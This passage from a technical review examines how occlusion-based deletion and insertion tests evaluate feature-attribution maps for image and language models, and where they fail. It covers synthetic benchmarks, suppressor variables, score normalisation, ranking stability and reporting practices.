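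Hao then ran a forward test that removed the letter with the highest score, recomputed the scores and repeated this until the string contained none of the pairs. Removing a letter always leaves another valid string, so the test needs no replacement value. The table shows the average share of each string that had to go, over 100 strings. Lower is better:

| Attribution | Counting network | State network |
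|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion map | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The forward test exposed some bad attributions. On the state network, the gradient, gradient times input and LRP gave a nonzero score only to the last letter of a string, and all three did about as badly as a random order.

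But the forward test cannot detect every error. In "aacb", removing the b destroys the only pair, so a map that highlights the b alone gets the best possible result. On the counting network, occlusion and gradient times input give both a's in such strings a score of zero, because removing one a leaves the other to complete the pair. These scores are false negatives, since the network does use the a's. The forward test misses them, as the AND model predicts.

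AttributionLab applies the same approach to images. Each image has four patches in different colours on a dark grey background, and about half the pixels inside each patch keep the background colour. The network counts the pixels of each patch colour and outputs the most common colour. Every coloured pixel adds 1 to the raw score for its colour. The correct attribution is therefore +1 for each pixel of the winning colour, −1 for each pixel of any other patch colour (because it lowers the winning colour's probability) and 0 for the background.

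Zhang and colleagues also gave the network an optional fault that imitates the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. When the fault is on, any colour outside the expected set disturbs the counts unpredictably. Their occlusion tests used black as the replacement value, which looks almost the same as the dark grey background but triggers the fault.

### Agreement with the correct attribution

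Zhang and colleagues compared eight attribution methods with the correct attribution for the winning colour. They ranked the methods by their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (the share of the correct attribution that the map recovers). They then ranked the same methods with deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-N, the correlation test with random sets of pixels that Schulz and colleagues also ran. These are the rank correlations with the F1 ranking:

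| Test | Fault on | Fault off |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (forward) | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Insertion (reverse) | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

All three tests agreed better with the F1 ranking when the fault was off, as we would expect if unfamiliar replacement values distort the tests. But eight methods are too few for precise conclusions. With eight items, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the six values does. Swapping two neighbouring methods can change the correlation by up to 0.17, more than the difference between 0.47 and 0.61. A comparison of this size can reveal a test that ranks methods almost perfectly or almost backwards, but it cannot establish that deletion is more reliable than insertion.

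Correlations computed from the ranks in the paper's appendix also differ from the published ones when the fault is on. They are −0.19 for deletion, −0.36 for insertion and 0.02 for Sensitivity-N. The published values may come from a slightly different set of methods. With either set of numbers, the two occlusion tests agreed poorly with the F1 ranking.

Some of this disagreement comes from the F1 score itself, which depends on the size of the attribution scores as well as their order. Suppose four of ten pixels are relevant, and a map gives them scores of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and gives the rest 0. The map ranks every relevant pixel above the others and its precision is 1, but its recall is $1.3/4 = 0.325$, so its F1 is 0.49. A map that gives all ten pixels a score of 1 does not rank them, but it has a higher F1 of 0.57, because its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 1.

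Integrated gradients came seventh on F1 but first in both occlusion tests. One reason could be uneven scores. Another could be that its baseline was black, according to the paper's main text, and the tests also use black as the replacement value.

The occlusion tests can also miss real errors in this network, even with the fault off. The network converts its counts into probabilities, and a lead of ten pixels over every other colour gives a probability above 0.999. Suppose an image has 100 red pixels, 80 blue ones and fewer of each remaining colour. An attribution scores 30 of the red pixels correctly but wrongly scores the other 70 as zero.

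In the forward test, the probability of red drops sharply after about 20 pixels are hidden. The reverse test hides the rival colours first, and the 30 correctly scored red pixels keep the probability high until almost the end. Both curves are nearly identical to those of a perfect attribution, although the map missed 70% of the relevant pixels and has an F1 of 0.46. Tracking the raw score for red would reveal the error, because every hidden red pixel lowers it by 1.

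A second AttributionLab network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the tests for this network, because hiding 30 white pixels brings the output back to its starting value. Their version replaces one pixel at a time with the true background colour and counts how often the output changes, which equals the number of white pixels hidden so far. Across 11 attribution maps, the adapted tests agreed almost perfectly with F1, at 0.98 for deletion, 0.94 for insertion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-N. The tests therefore work very well when every relevant input has its own visible effect, which an ordinary network does not guarantee.

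### Edited attribution maps

Li and colleagues introduced errors by changing existing maps. They used VGG16, 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and maps from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and Extremal Perturbation. They edited each map in three ways, once to remove attribution and once to add it:

| Edit | Attribution removed | Attribution added |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Subtract 0.6 from every pixel | Add 0.6 to every pixel |
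| Random | Subtract a random amount, up to 0.6, from each pixel | Add a random amount, up to 0.6, to each pixel |
| Partial | Set pixels between the 60th and 80th percentiles to 0 | Raise the lowest 40% of pixels to the 80th percentile |

For each test, they plotted separate curves for the original maps, the maps with attribution removed and the maps with attribution added, then measured the distance between the two closest curves. The average distance was 0.019 for deletion and 0.014 for ROAD, the test that fills hidden pixels from their neighbours. In both tests, the curves for added and removed attribution overlapped. The distance was much larger for the paper's own measures, which use the size of the scores, at 0.183 for soundness and 0.503 for completeness.

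This result follows largely from the choice of edits. Adding 0.6 to every pixel does not change the ranking, so it cannot affect a test that uses only the ranking. The random edits do change the ranking, but in the same way on average whether they add or remove attribution. Subtracting a random amount between 0 and 0.6 is equivalent to adding a random amount in that range and then subtracting 0.6 from every pixel.

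Only the partial edits change the ranking in two different ways. They leave the top fifth of pixels untouched, and a forward curve usually falls most while those pixels are being hidden. Li and colleagues used only the forward versions of deletion and ROAD in this experiment. A reverse test might have distinguished the partial edits, because raising the lowest 40% of pixels changes which pixels the test hides first.

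It is also unclear whether every edit made the maps worse. Nobody knows the correct attribution for VGG16, so some of the removed scores may already have been wrong, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They avoided this problem in a separate check on a linear model that adds up 200 inputs, for which the correct attribution is known. Removing scores lowered completeness but left soundness at 1, while adding scores lowered soundness and raised completeness. (The paper's text reverses the completeness result, which contradicts the experiment's design.) They did not report deletion or ROAD results for this model, although it would have been a better test than VGG16 of whether occlusion detects known errors.

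### Regions marked by medical experts

In medical imaging, researchers can compare an attribution with an expert's outline of the relevant region. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* uses outlines of disease in pressure recordings of the oesophagus, chest X-rays and brain scans. The researchers took integrated gradients maps in which 65% to 92% of the attribution lay outside the outline, depending on the dataset, and set the scores outside the outline to zero.

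If the outside scores were false positives, the edited maps should produce low curves in a forward test. According to the main text, they did not do so on any of the three datasets. The appendix has a weaker version, in which the edited maps were "not consistently among the lowest curves".

The researchers give two possible explanations and do not choose between them. The network may use information outside the outline, in which case the test was right and the editing removed correct scores. Or the replaced pixels may have disturbed the network so much that the test failed. A third possibility is that the ranking inside the outline was poor, since the editing did not change the order of those pixels. An outline shows where an expert sees disease, but a network can rely on other parts of the image, as VGG16 did with the watermark on photographs of cartons.

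In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) tested an expert's annotation by hiding the annotated region. Their networks take 32 frames of a heart ultrasound as input and estimate the ejection fraction, which is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Experts had traced the ventricle in two of the frames, one when it was full and one when it had contracted.

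Han and Kim divided each frame into a 7 by 7 grid and filled the cells containing the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of cells outside the ventricle. When they first hid the ventricle in only the two traced frames, a video transformer's estimate changed by an average of 1.73 percentage points, compared with 1.82 for the control. From this result, a researcher would conclude that the network does not use the ventricle and that high attribution scores there are false positives.

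When Han and Kim hid the ventricle in all 32 frames, the estimate changed twice as much as it did with the control. The first version of the experiment had left 30 frames intact, and these supplied the missing evidence, much like the duplicates in an OR model. The annotation was in the right place, but that version hid too little of the evidence to show that the network used it.

They also checked whether the network was using a region that the experts had not traced, by hiding the parts of the attribution map's highlighted region that lay outside the ventricle. In just 3.3% of the transformer's cases, this region mattered but the ventricle did not, so an incomplete annotation was rarely the explanation. In 62% of cases, hiding either region had no clear effect. That does not prove the network ignored the ventricle, because it may have inferred the same information from the surrounding muscle.

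A convolutional network trained on the same videos relied more on the ventricle than the transformer did. Hiding the ventricle in all frames had six times the effect of the control. Yet after adjusting for chance, the attribution maps overlapped the tracings only 18% more for this network than for the transformer. Han and Kim used a different attribution method for each network, which may explain some of this difference. Even within the transformer's results, the overlap score was no better than chance at identifying the cases in which the ventricle mattered most. Overlap with an expert's tracing is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what the network uses.

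### Suppressor variables and two meanings of "false positive"

Even when we know exactly how a network works, we may disagree about which inputs are false positives. One disputed case is a suppressor variable, an input that has no statistical relationship with the label on its own but helps a network remove noise from another input. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) gives the example of background pixels that show the general lighting in a photograph. These pixels contain no information about which object is present, but a network can use them to correct the object's brightness.

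A small example shows how this affects the tests. Let the label be the sign of $z$, which is either +1 or −1, and let the noise $\eta$ be either +2 or −2, with all four combinations equally likely. The network receives three inputs:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad x_3 = \text{unrelated noise}$$

The network calculates $x_1 - x_2 = z$ and is always right. If we replace $x_2$ with its average value of 0, the network uses the sign of $z + \eta$. The noise $\eta$ is larger than the signal $z$, so this sign always matches the noise, and accuracy falls to 50%. The output depends on $x_2$, although $x_2$ alone is useless for predicting the label.

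Clark and colleagues count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the label or linked to it by the data's design. By this definition, a high score for $x_2$ is a false positive. The same score is correct if a false positive is instead defined as a highly ranked input that the output does not depend on.

Occlusion tests follow the second definition. The reverse curve falls at step 2 with the ranking $x_1, x_2, x_3$, but at step 1 with the ranking $x_1, x_3, x_2$, as if $x_2$ were a false negative. Under the definition used by Clark and colleagues, however, neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ is important, so both rankings are equally good. The forward curve falls at step 1 for both rankings.

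Hooker and colleagues justified retraining with artificial data in which the 12 inputs without a signal are also suppressor variables. Retraining therefore gave the right answer by the statistical definition, although the original model depended on those inputs.

Clark and colleagues built larger examples from 64 by 64 pixel images, in which T-shaped and L-shaped blocks determine the class. In one version, every background pixel has independent noise, so the background is useless for predicting the class. In another, they smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels vary together, which can turn background pixels near a shape into suppressors.

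They tested 16 attribution methods on three types of network. Popular methods often did not identify the shapes significantly better than random scores or simple edge detectors did. One of their measures is the share of the total attribution that falls on the shapes. It penalises scores on the background but not leaving out part of a shape, because a network may not need the whole shape. This is a direct measure of false positives by the statistical definition. With a smoothed background, however, it also penalises an attribution for correctly identifying suppressors that the network uses.

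### Measuring false positives directly

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, measured false positives without hiding pixels in ranked order. They created a dataset called BAM by pasting objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten types of scene. Every type of object appears in every type of scene, so the objects don't help a network identify scenes. A network that did this task was correct 94.0% of the time with the objects present and 95.5% without them.

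An attribution for this network should therefore give a pasted dog a lower average score than the piece of scenery it covers. Yang and Kim define the false-positive rate as the share of correctly classified images in which the dog's score is not lower. Scores for randomly chosen regions would give a rate of about 50%. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the lowest rates of the methods they tested.

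They also varied how useful the dog was. When dogs appeared in only one of the ten types of scene, bamboo forest, removing them lowered the network's accuracy on that scene from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten types, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in usefulness, but guided backpropagation continued to highlight the dog's edges almost as strongly.

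Another BAM measure works with any image network that has accessible gradients. Yang and Kim add a dog to a photograph and adjust the dog's pixels until the network's raw scores for every class are almost the same as without it. If the average attribution in that region then changes by more than 10%, they count it as a false positive. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the region much higher attribution in over 80% of the examples.

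These rates isolate one type of error, which a forward curve cannot do. But the second measure shows only that the dog as a whole has no effect on the output. Some of its pixels may raise a class score while others lower it by the same amount, and the adjustment process encourages this kind of cancellation. Large positive scores for some pixels and large negative scores for others could then be correct. Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores, so they would count such an attribution as a false positive. BAM also does not measure false negatives, so an attribution could miss most of the scenery the network uses and still do well if it gives the pasted object a low score.

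*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, considers both kinds of error. Suppose a user selects every input whose score is above some threshold, taking those to be the inputs that matter. The true-positive rate is how often the user selects an input when it matters, and the false-positive rate is how often the user selects an input when it does not. A useful attribution has a higher true-positive rate than false-positive rate.

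Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible networks, some popular attribution methods are in the worst case no better than guessing at showing how the network responds to small changes around the input. Their guaranteed true-positive rate is no higher than their worst-case false-positive rate. The result covers methods, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, whose scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, and whose scores for the sum of two networks equal the sum of the scores for each.

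Suppose two networks each take a single input, and both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input. Near the real input, the first network's output is flat, while the second's changes steeply. Integrated gradients gives the input a score of 1 in both networks, because the score has to equal the difference in output between the baseline and the real input. A user cannot tell from this score which network would respond to a small change in the input.

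When an occlusion test replaces the feature with its baseline value, both networks' outputs fall from 1 to 0, so the score of 1 is correct for both. But for a user who wants to know whether a small change to the feature matters, that score is a false positive in the flat network.

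## Turning the two curves into a verdict

For an ordinary trained network, a researcher usually has to judge a ranking from its forward and reverse curves alone. Suppose we call a result good if the attribution clearly beats a random order, and ideally other attribution methods too. There are then four possible outcomes:

| Forward test | Reverse test | What this suggests | What else could cause it |
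|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The inputs that the network uses are near the top | The attribution uses the same replacement value as the test, or someone tuned it on the test |
| Good | Poor | A relevant input ranks too low (AND-like network), or irrelevant inputs rank at the top (OR-like network) | The network breaks down when a few patches are covered, or a high random baseline leaves little room in the reverse test |
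| Poor | Good | Irrelevant inputs rank at the top (AND-like network), or duplicates rank too low (OR-like network) | Many top inputs have nearly equal scores, or a low random baseline leaves little room in the forward test |
| Poor | Poor | The ranking is close to random, or a nearly additive network has one badly misplaced input | The ranking treats negative scores wrongly, or the replacement disturbs the network whatever the order |

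To narrow down the causes of a poor forward result, the researcher can run the network again with only the top-ranked patches visible. If these restore the original answer, they contain evidence for it, and the ranking has probably missed duplicates of it further down. Otherwise, the patches may be irrelevant, or they may work only together with a lower-ranked patch.

When the reverse curve falls early, the researcher can hide the suspect patch alone, using two different replacements. If the output drops both times, the attribution method probably missed an important input. If it drops with only one replacement, the network may be reacting to that replacement.

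### A good reverse result and a weaker forward one

*VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attribution method that did well in the reverse test and less well in the forward test. The method adds small networks called gates to a trained vision transformer. Each gate selects which patches to keep, and a patch is kept only if every gate selects it. The gates are trained to hide as many patches as possible while keeping the transformer's class probabilities close to their original values.

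They tested it on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 against three other methods. Besides accuracy, they measured how far the class probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The areas under the curves were:

| Attribution method | Forward, accuracy (lower is better) | Reverse, accuracy (higher is better) | Forward, KL (higher is better) | Reverse, KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
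| Vision DiffMask | 12.9 | 21.8 | 39.3 | 17.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.6 | 14.7 | 43.6 | 37.8 |
| Attention rollout | 18.8 | 17.8 | 23.5 | 26.1 |
| Method by Chefer and colleagues | 9.8 | 17.1 | 50.5 | 31.2 |

Vision DiffMask won the reverse test by a wide margin but came third in the forward test. On the usual reading, it has few false negatives but some false positives. Nalmpantis and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the method's scores, which fall into two groups, relevant and irrelevant, with little variation within each. On a photograph of an aeroplane, Vision DiffMask marked the whole aeroplane, while attention rollout concentrated on the fins. The forward test therefore started with a more or less arbitrary part of the aeroplane for Vision DiffMask but with the fins for attention rollout.

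Ties explain only part of the pattern. In the additive network whose five inputs contribute 5, 3, 2, 0 and 0, if an attribution separates the first three inputs from the last two but orders the three at random, the forward sum rises from 17 to 20 on average and the reverse sum falls from 43 to 40. The ties therefore worsen both scores by 3. The lead in the reverse test probably comes from the training, which rewards almost exactly what that test measures. Ordering the patches inside the relevant group by another method's scores and repeating the forward test would help check the effect of ties.

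The paper's table doesn't include a random order, but its two accuracy columns provide a rough substitute, because a random order has equal forward and reverse areas on average. Attention rollout was no better than chance on this network. Its forward area was 18.8 and its reverse area was 17.8, so hiding its top-ranked patches did slightly less damage than hiding its bottom-ranked ones.

### What a single number hides

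Two forward curves can have the same area and very different shapes:

| Share hidden | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution P | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Attribution Q | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both areas are 0.39. P's top fifth contains inputs that matter, but the network still gets many photographs right after losing 60% of the pixels, so P has probably missed some evidence. Removing Q's top fifth has little effect, but by 60% the evidence is gone. P is therefore the better choice for someone who looks only at the brightest part of a heatmap, and Q is better for removing all the evidence.

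Schulz and colleagues summarise both tests in one number, the area between their two scaled curves:

$$\text{score} = \int_0^1 \big[s_{\text{reverse}}(q) - s_{\text{forward}}(q)\big]\,dq$$

Here $q$ is the share of the photograph hidden. In the earlier five-step example, the score is $0.77 - 0.275 = 0.495$. Apart from scaling, this score equals the symmetric relevance gain. That measure includes the reverse curve because the forward test rewards any tiles that disrupt the network quickly, even if they contain no meaningful information.

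A random order scored 0.000 in their experiments, so the other scores can be read as improvements over chance. On ResNet-50 with small tiles, integrated gradients scored 0.401, Grad-CAM 0.536 and their own method, IBA, 0.573. The plain gradient scored only 0.002, but saliency maps, which use the gradient's absolute value, scored 0.287. The gradient's poor results therefore came largely from its signs.

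Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA's settings to get the best value of this same score, while the competing methods used the settings their inventors recommended. Changing IBA's main setting lowered its score to 0.534, a larger difference than its narrow lead over GuidedGrad-CAM.

Like the symmetric relevance gain, this score doesn't show which test an attribution did well on. Suppose a random order has an area of 0.40 in both tests. One attribution has a forward area of 0.10 and a reverse area of 0.40, and another has areas of 0.40 and 0.70. Both score 0.30, although the first beats the random order only in the forward test and the second only in the reverse test.

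### Scores with the same order but different sizes

Li and colleagues compare two attribution maps for three inputs, (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100). Both maps rank the inputs in the same order, with the third first and the first last, so they produce identical occlusion curves. But the third input's score is 1.5 times the second's in one map and about 90 times the second's in the other. Li and colleagues' soundness and completeness measures take the sizes of the scores into account.

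Sensitivity-N, the test with random sets of inputs, also uses the sizes of the scores. If the three inputs' true contributions are 1, 2 and 3 and the test hides one input at a time, the correlation between the scores and the drops in output is 1 for the first map and 0.87 for the second. But adding a constant to every score does not change the correlation, because all the sets in one round contain the same number of inputs.

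Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, add a penalty to the ordinary tests. After $k$ steps of an insertion test, let $\text{MR}_k$ be the network's probability for the class, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $\text{DR}_k$ be the share of the total attribution uncovered so far. The score is

$$\text{MAS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N} \text{MR}_k - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N} \big|\text{MR}_k - \text{DR}_k\big|$$

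where $N$ is the number of steps. If the three inputs contribute 1, 2 and 3 to the output, the first map has no penalty and scores 0.78. The second claims 98% of its attribution at the first step, when the output has recovered only half of its value, and scores 0.57.

In one example from Walker and colleagues, a photograph of a warplane, a variant of integrated gradients beat guided backpropagation on the ordinary insertion curve by 0.992 to 0.975. With the penalty, guided backpropagation won by 0.908 to 0.809. Walker and colleagues regard this as a correction because the integrated gradients map looks much noisier, but a cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful to the network.

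The penalty also relies on the output changing in proportion to the attribution, which doesn't happen when inputs interact. In an OR model with three relevant inputs, a map that assigns its whole score to one of them has no penalty in the insertion test, while a map that divides the score equally has a penalty of 0.33. In the deletion test, the equal map does better, with a penalty of 0.33 against 0.67 for the single-input map.

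### Comparing areas across networks

Researchers sometimes use these areas to decide which of two networks is easier to explain. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show why this can go wrong, starting with two linear models of four inputs that are all equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

The correct attribution for each model is its list of weights. With these attributions, the average drop in the forward test, where higher is better, is 0.75 for $f_1$ and 0.90 for $f_2$. In the reverse test, where lower is better, it is 0.50 for $f_1$ and 0.35 for $f_2$. $f_2$ scores better on both tests only because it relies mostly on one input.

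Interactions have an even larger effect. One of their toy models combines two pairs of inputs with OR, and another combines the same pairs with AND:

$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

The best possible ranking for $f_3$ has an average forward drop of 0.60, while the worst possible ranking for $f_4$ has 0.65. A researcher who compared the raw numbers would therefore prefer the worst explanation of $f_4$ to the best explanation of $f_3$.

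Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest average drop that any order of hiding can produce for a given network and input, and to rescale:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Perfect attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$ now both score 1 in the forward test and 0 in the reverse test. For texts of up to 12 words, Edin and colleagues tried every possible order. For longer texts they used a beam search, which builds orders one token at a time and keeps only the few most promising. Keeping five was enough for most datasets, but they had to keep 1,000 for AG-News.

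They applied this to language models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible drop was about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 is excellent for the first and mediocre for the second. The rescaling changed the ranking of the models far more than that of the attribution methods. On long Yelp reviews, the Kendall correlation between the old and new rankings (1 means no change) was 0.87 for models in the forward test and 0.47 in the reverse test. For methods, it was 0.97 in both tests. On AG-News, the correlation in the forward test was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods.

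These results cast doubt on comparisons of raw scores between models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had made such comparisons. The earlier comparison of bird-recognition networks by Kibria and Lafond has the same weakness. But raw scores are usually good enough for choosing between attribution methods on one network.

Some differences between models remained after the rescaling. For the best attribution method, the forward score on long Yelp reviews was 0.75 for a BERT model trained on film reviews and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect that the assumptions behind attribution methods fit the BERT model better, but they did not test this.

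### Rankings made for the test

The removal order that produces the largest possible drop is itself a ranking, and by construction no attribution method can beat it on the forward test. *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* (Wang and Wang, 2024) uses a framework called TRACE to search for this order directly by optimizing the test score.

When a search finds a removal order with a high score, the order may correctly show what to remove first, or the search may have found patches whose removal happens to disrupt the network. The score alone cannot distinguish these cases.

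Checking a ranking optimised for one test on the other is a useful safeguard. In the AND model $f_4$, the ranking $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$ gets the best possible forward result, an average drop of 0.925, because hiding $x_1$ and then $x_3$ disables both pairs. Its average drop in the reverse test is also 0.925, which is the worst possible result there. Hama and colleagues proved that this conflict does not arise in logistic regression.

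Searching for good settings, as Schulz and colleagues did, is a milder form of optimisation than training the attribution method on the test's own objective. A fairer comparison would give every method the same amount of tuning, on photographs and replacement values that the final test does not use.

### How stable the rankings are

A verdict is more useful if it carries over to the next photograph. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychology that shows how far a group of raters agree. Each photograph acts as a rater that ranks the attribution methods:

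$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the photographs' rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. $\alpha$ is 1 if every photograph gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. When $\alpha$ is low, the average over many photographs is a poor guide to which method will do best on a new one.

Walker and colleagues calculated $\alpha$ for 5,000 images from each of two collections, ImageNet and a set of satellite photographs. They compared only three attributions per network, chosen to look very different, which should make consistent rankings easier:

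| Score | ImageNet, ResNet-101 | ImageNet, vision transformer | Satellite, ResNet-101 | Satellite, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.378 | 0.330 | 0.181 | 0.117 |
| Insertion | 0.479 | 0.128 | 0.015 | 0.056 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.657 | 0.448 | 0.071 | 0.162 |

Combining the tests helped on ImageNet, but no version ranked the methods consistently on satellite photographs. The combined score with the magnitude penalty was more consistent in all four columns, ranging from 0.237 to 0.715. But a consistent score can still be wrong, for example if it always rewards tidy maps.

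*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes raising $\alpha$ by changing how the network is trained rather than how the score is defined.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 attribution methods on eight image collections, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most tests had a low $\alpha$, and no test was the most consistent on every collection. The best method also depended on the data. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's results over several reference images and so takes more computation, beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs by most measures, but on handwritten digits it did worse on most images by almost every measure.

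The choice of replacement mattered less in their study than in some others. On ImageNet, forward scores with the mean colour correlated at 0.87 with scores from blur and 0.85 with scores from random values. The forward test hid at most 15% of the pixels, so most of each photograph remained intact. Their insertion test uncovered at most 15%, so most of each image was replacement pixels, and the correlation between the mean colour and random values was only 0.54.

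Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, tested eight attribution methods on six convolutional networks and four image collections. They counted two rankings as strongly correlated if the correlation was above 0.8:

| What changed between the two rankings | Strongly correlated pairs |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The image collection | 5 of 18 |
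| The direction of the test | 0 of 9 |

ROAD had made the forward and reverse rankings agree better on CIFAR-10, but it produced no strong correlations in the four cases tested. The rankings stayed nearly the same at different stages of one network's training, however. A network's results may therefore still apply after a little more training, but they don't reliably predict the results for a different network.

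Gevaert and colleagues concluded that forward and reverse scores are largely redundant and that researchers can save time by running only one test. The last row of the table seems to contradict this because the two studies measured different things. Gevaert and colleagues checked whether each method did well on the same images in both tests, while Duan and colleagues checked whether both tests ranked the methods in the same order. The second comparison is the relevant one for choosing a method, and it supports running both tests.

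Duan and colleagues also combined 26 rankings into a leaderboard called Meta-Rank. The difference between two methods' scores is the log odds that one beats the other. The top two, gradient times input (2.32) and integrated gradients (2.07), are so close that the first should beat the second only about 56% of the time.

The top three methods, which include DeepLIFT, all compare the input with a baseline. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) show in *The Directed Prediction Change* that occlusion tests favour such methods. They prove that, under mild conditions, these methods get the best possible result on a linear model if their scores match the effect of replacing inputs with the baseline. In their experiments on credit records and skin images, the plain gradient did little better than random on linear models, although it correctly describes the effect of a small change to the input.

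Their alternative accounts for whether hiding an input raises or lowers its value. For example, if the gradient is positive and the replacement raises the input, they expect the output to rise. This corrects for the direction of each input's change but not for its size, which reversed the ranking in the saver example.

### What a study should report

Forward tests are still in use on current language models. *DeltaTrace* (2026) ranks the tokens that the model Qwen3-8B received, replaces the highest-ranked ones with an end-of-sequence token in 20 steps, and measures how probable the model's original reasoning and answer remain. The stored reasoning may repeat facts from the hidden tokens, which would soften the fall for the same reason that duplicates do. Details like these affect what a score means, so a reader needs at least the following:

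- Both curves, not only their areas, with the number of steps and the share of the input hidden at the end.
- The curve for a random order on the same network and inputs, which shows how much room each test had.
- The replacement value, and the results with at least one other that works differently, such as a plain colour and a diffusion model.
- The patch size, or for text, how the program combined scores into tokens.
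- Whether the ranking used signed or absolute scores, when the program took absolute values, and how it broke ties.
- The spread over inputs, as well as the average.

A method can have the better average score and still lose on most photographs. If method A beats method B by 0.20 on 40 photographs and loses by 0.05 on the other 60, A leads by 0.05 on average. Gevaert and colleagues recommend comparing methods photograph by photograph with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, and then reporting the share of photographs on which each method wins.
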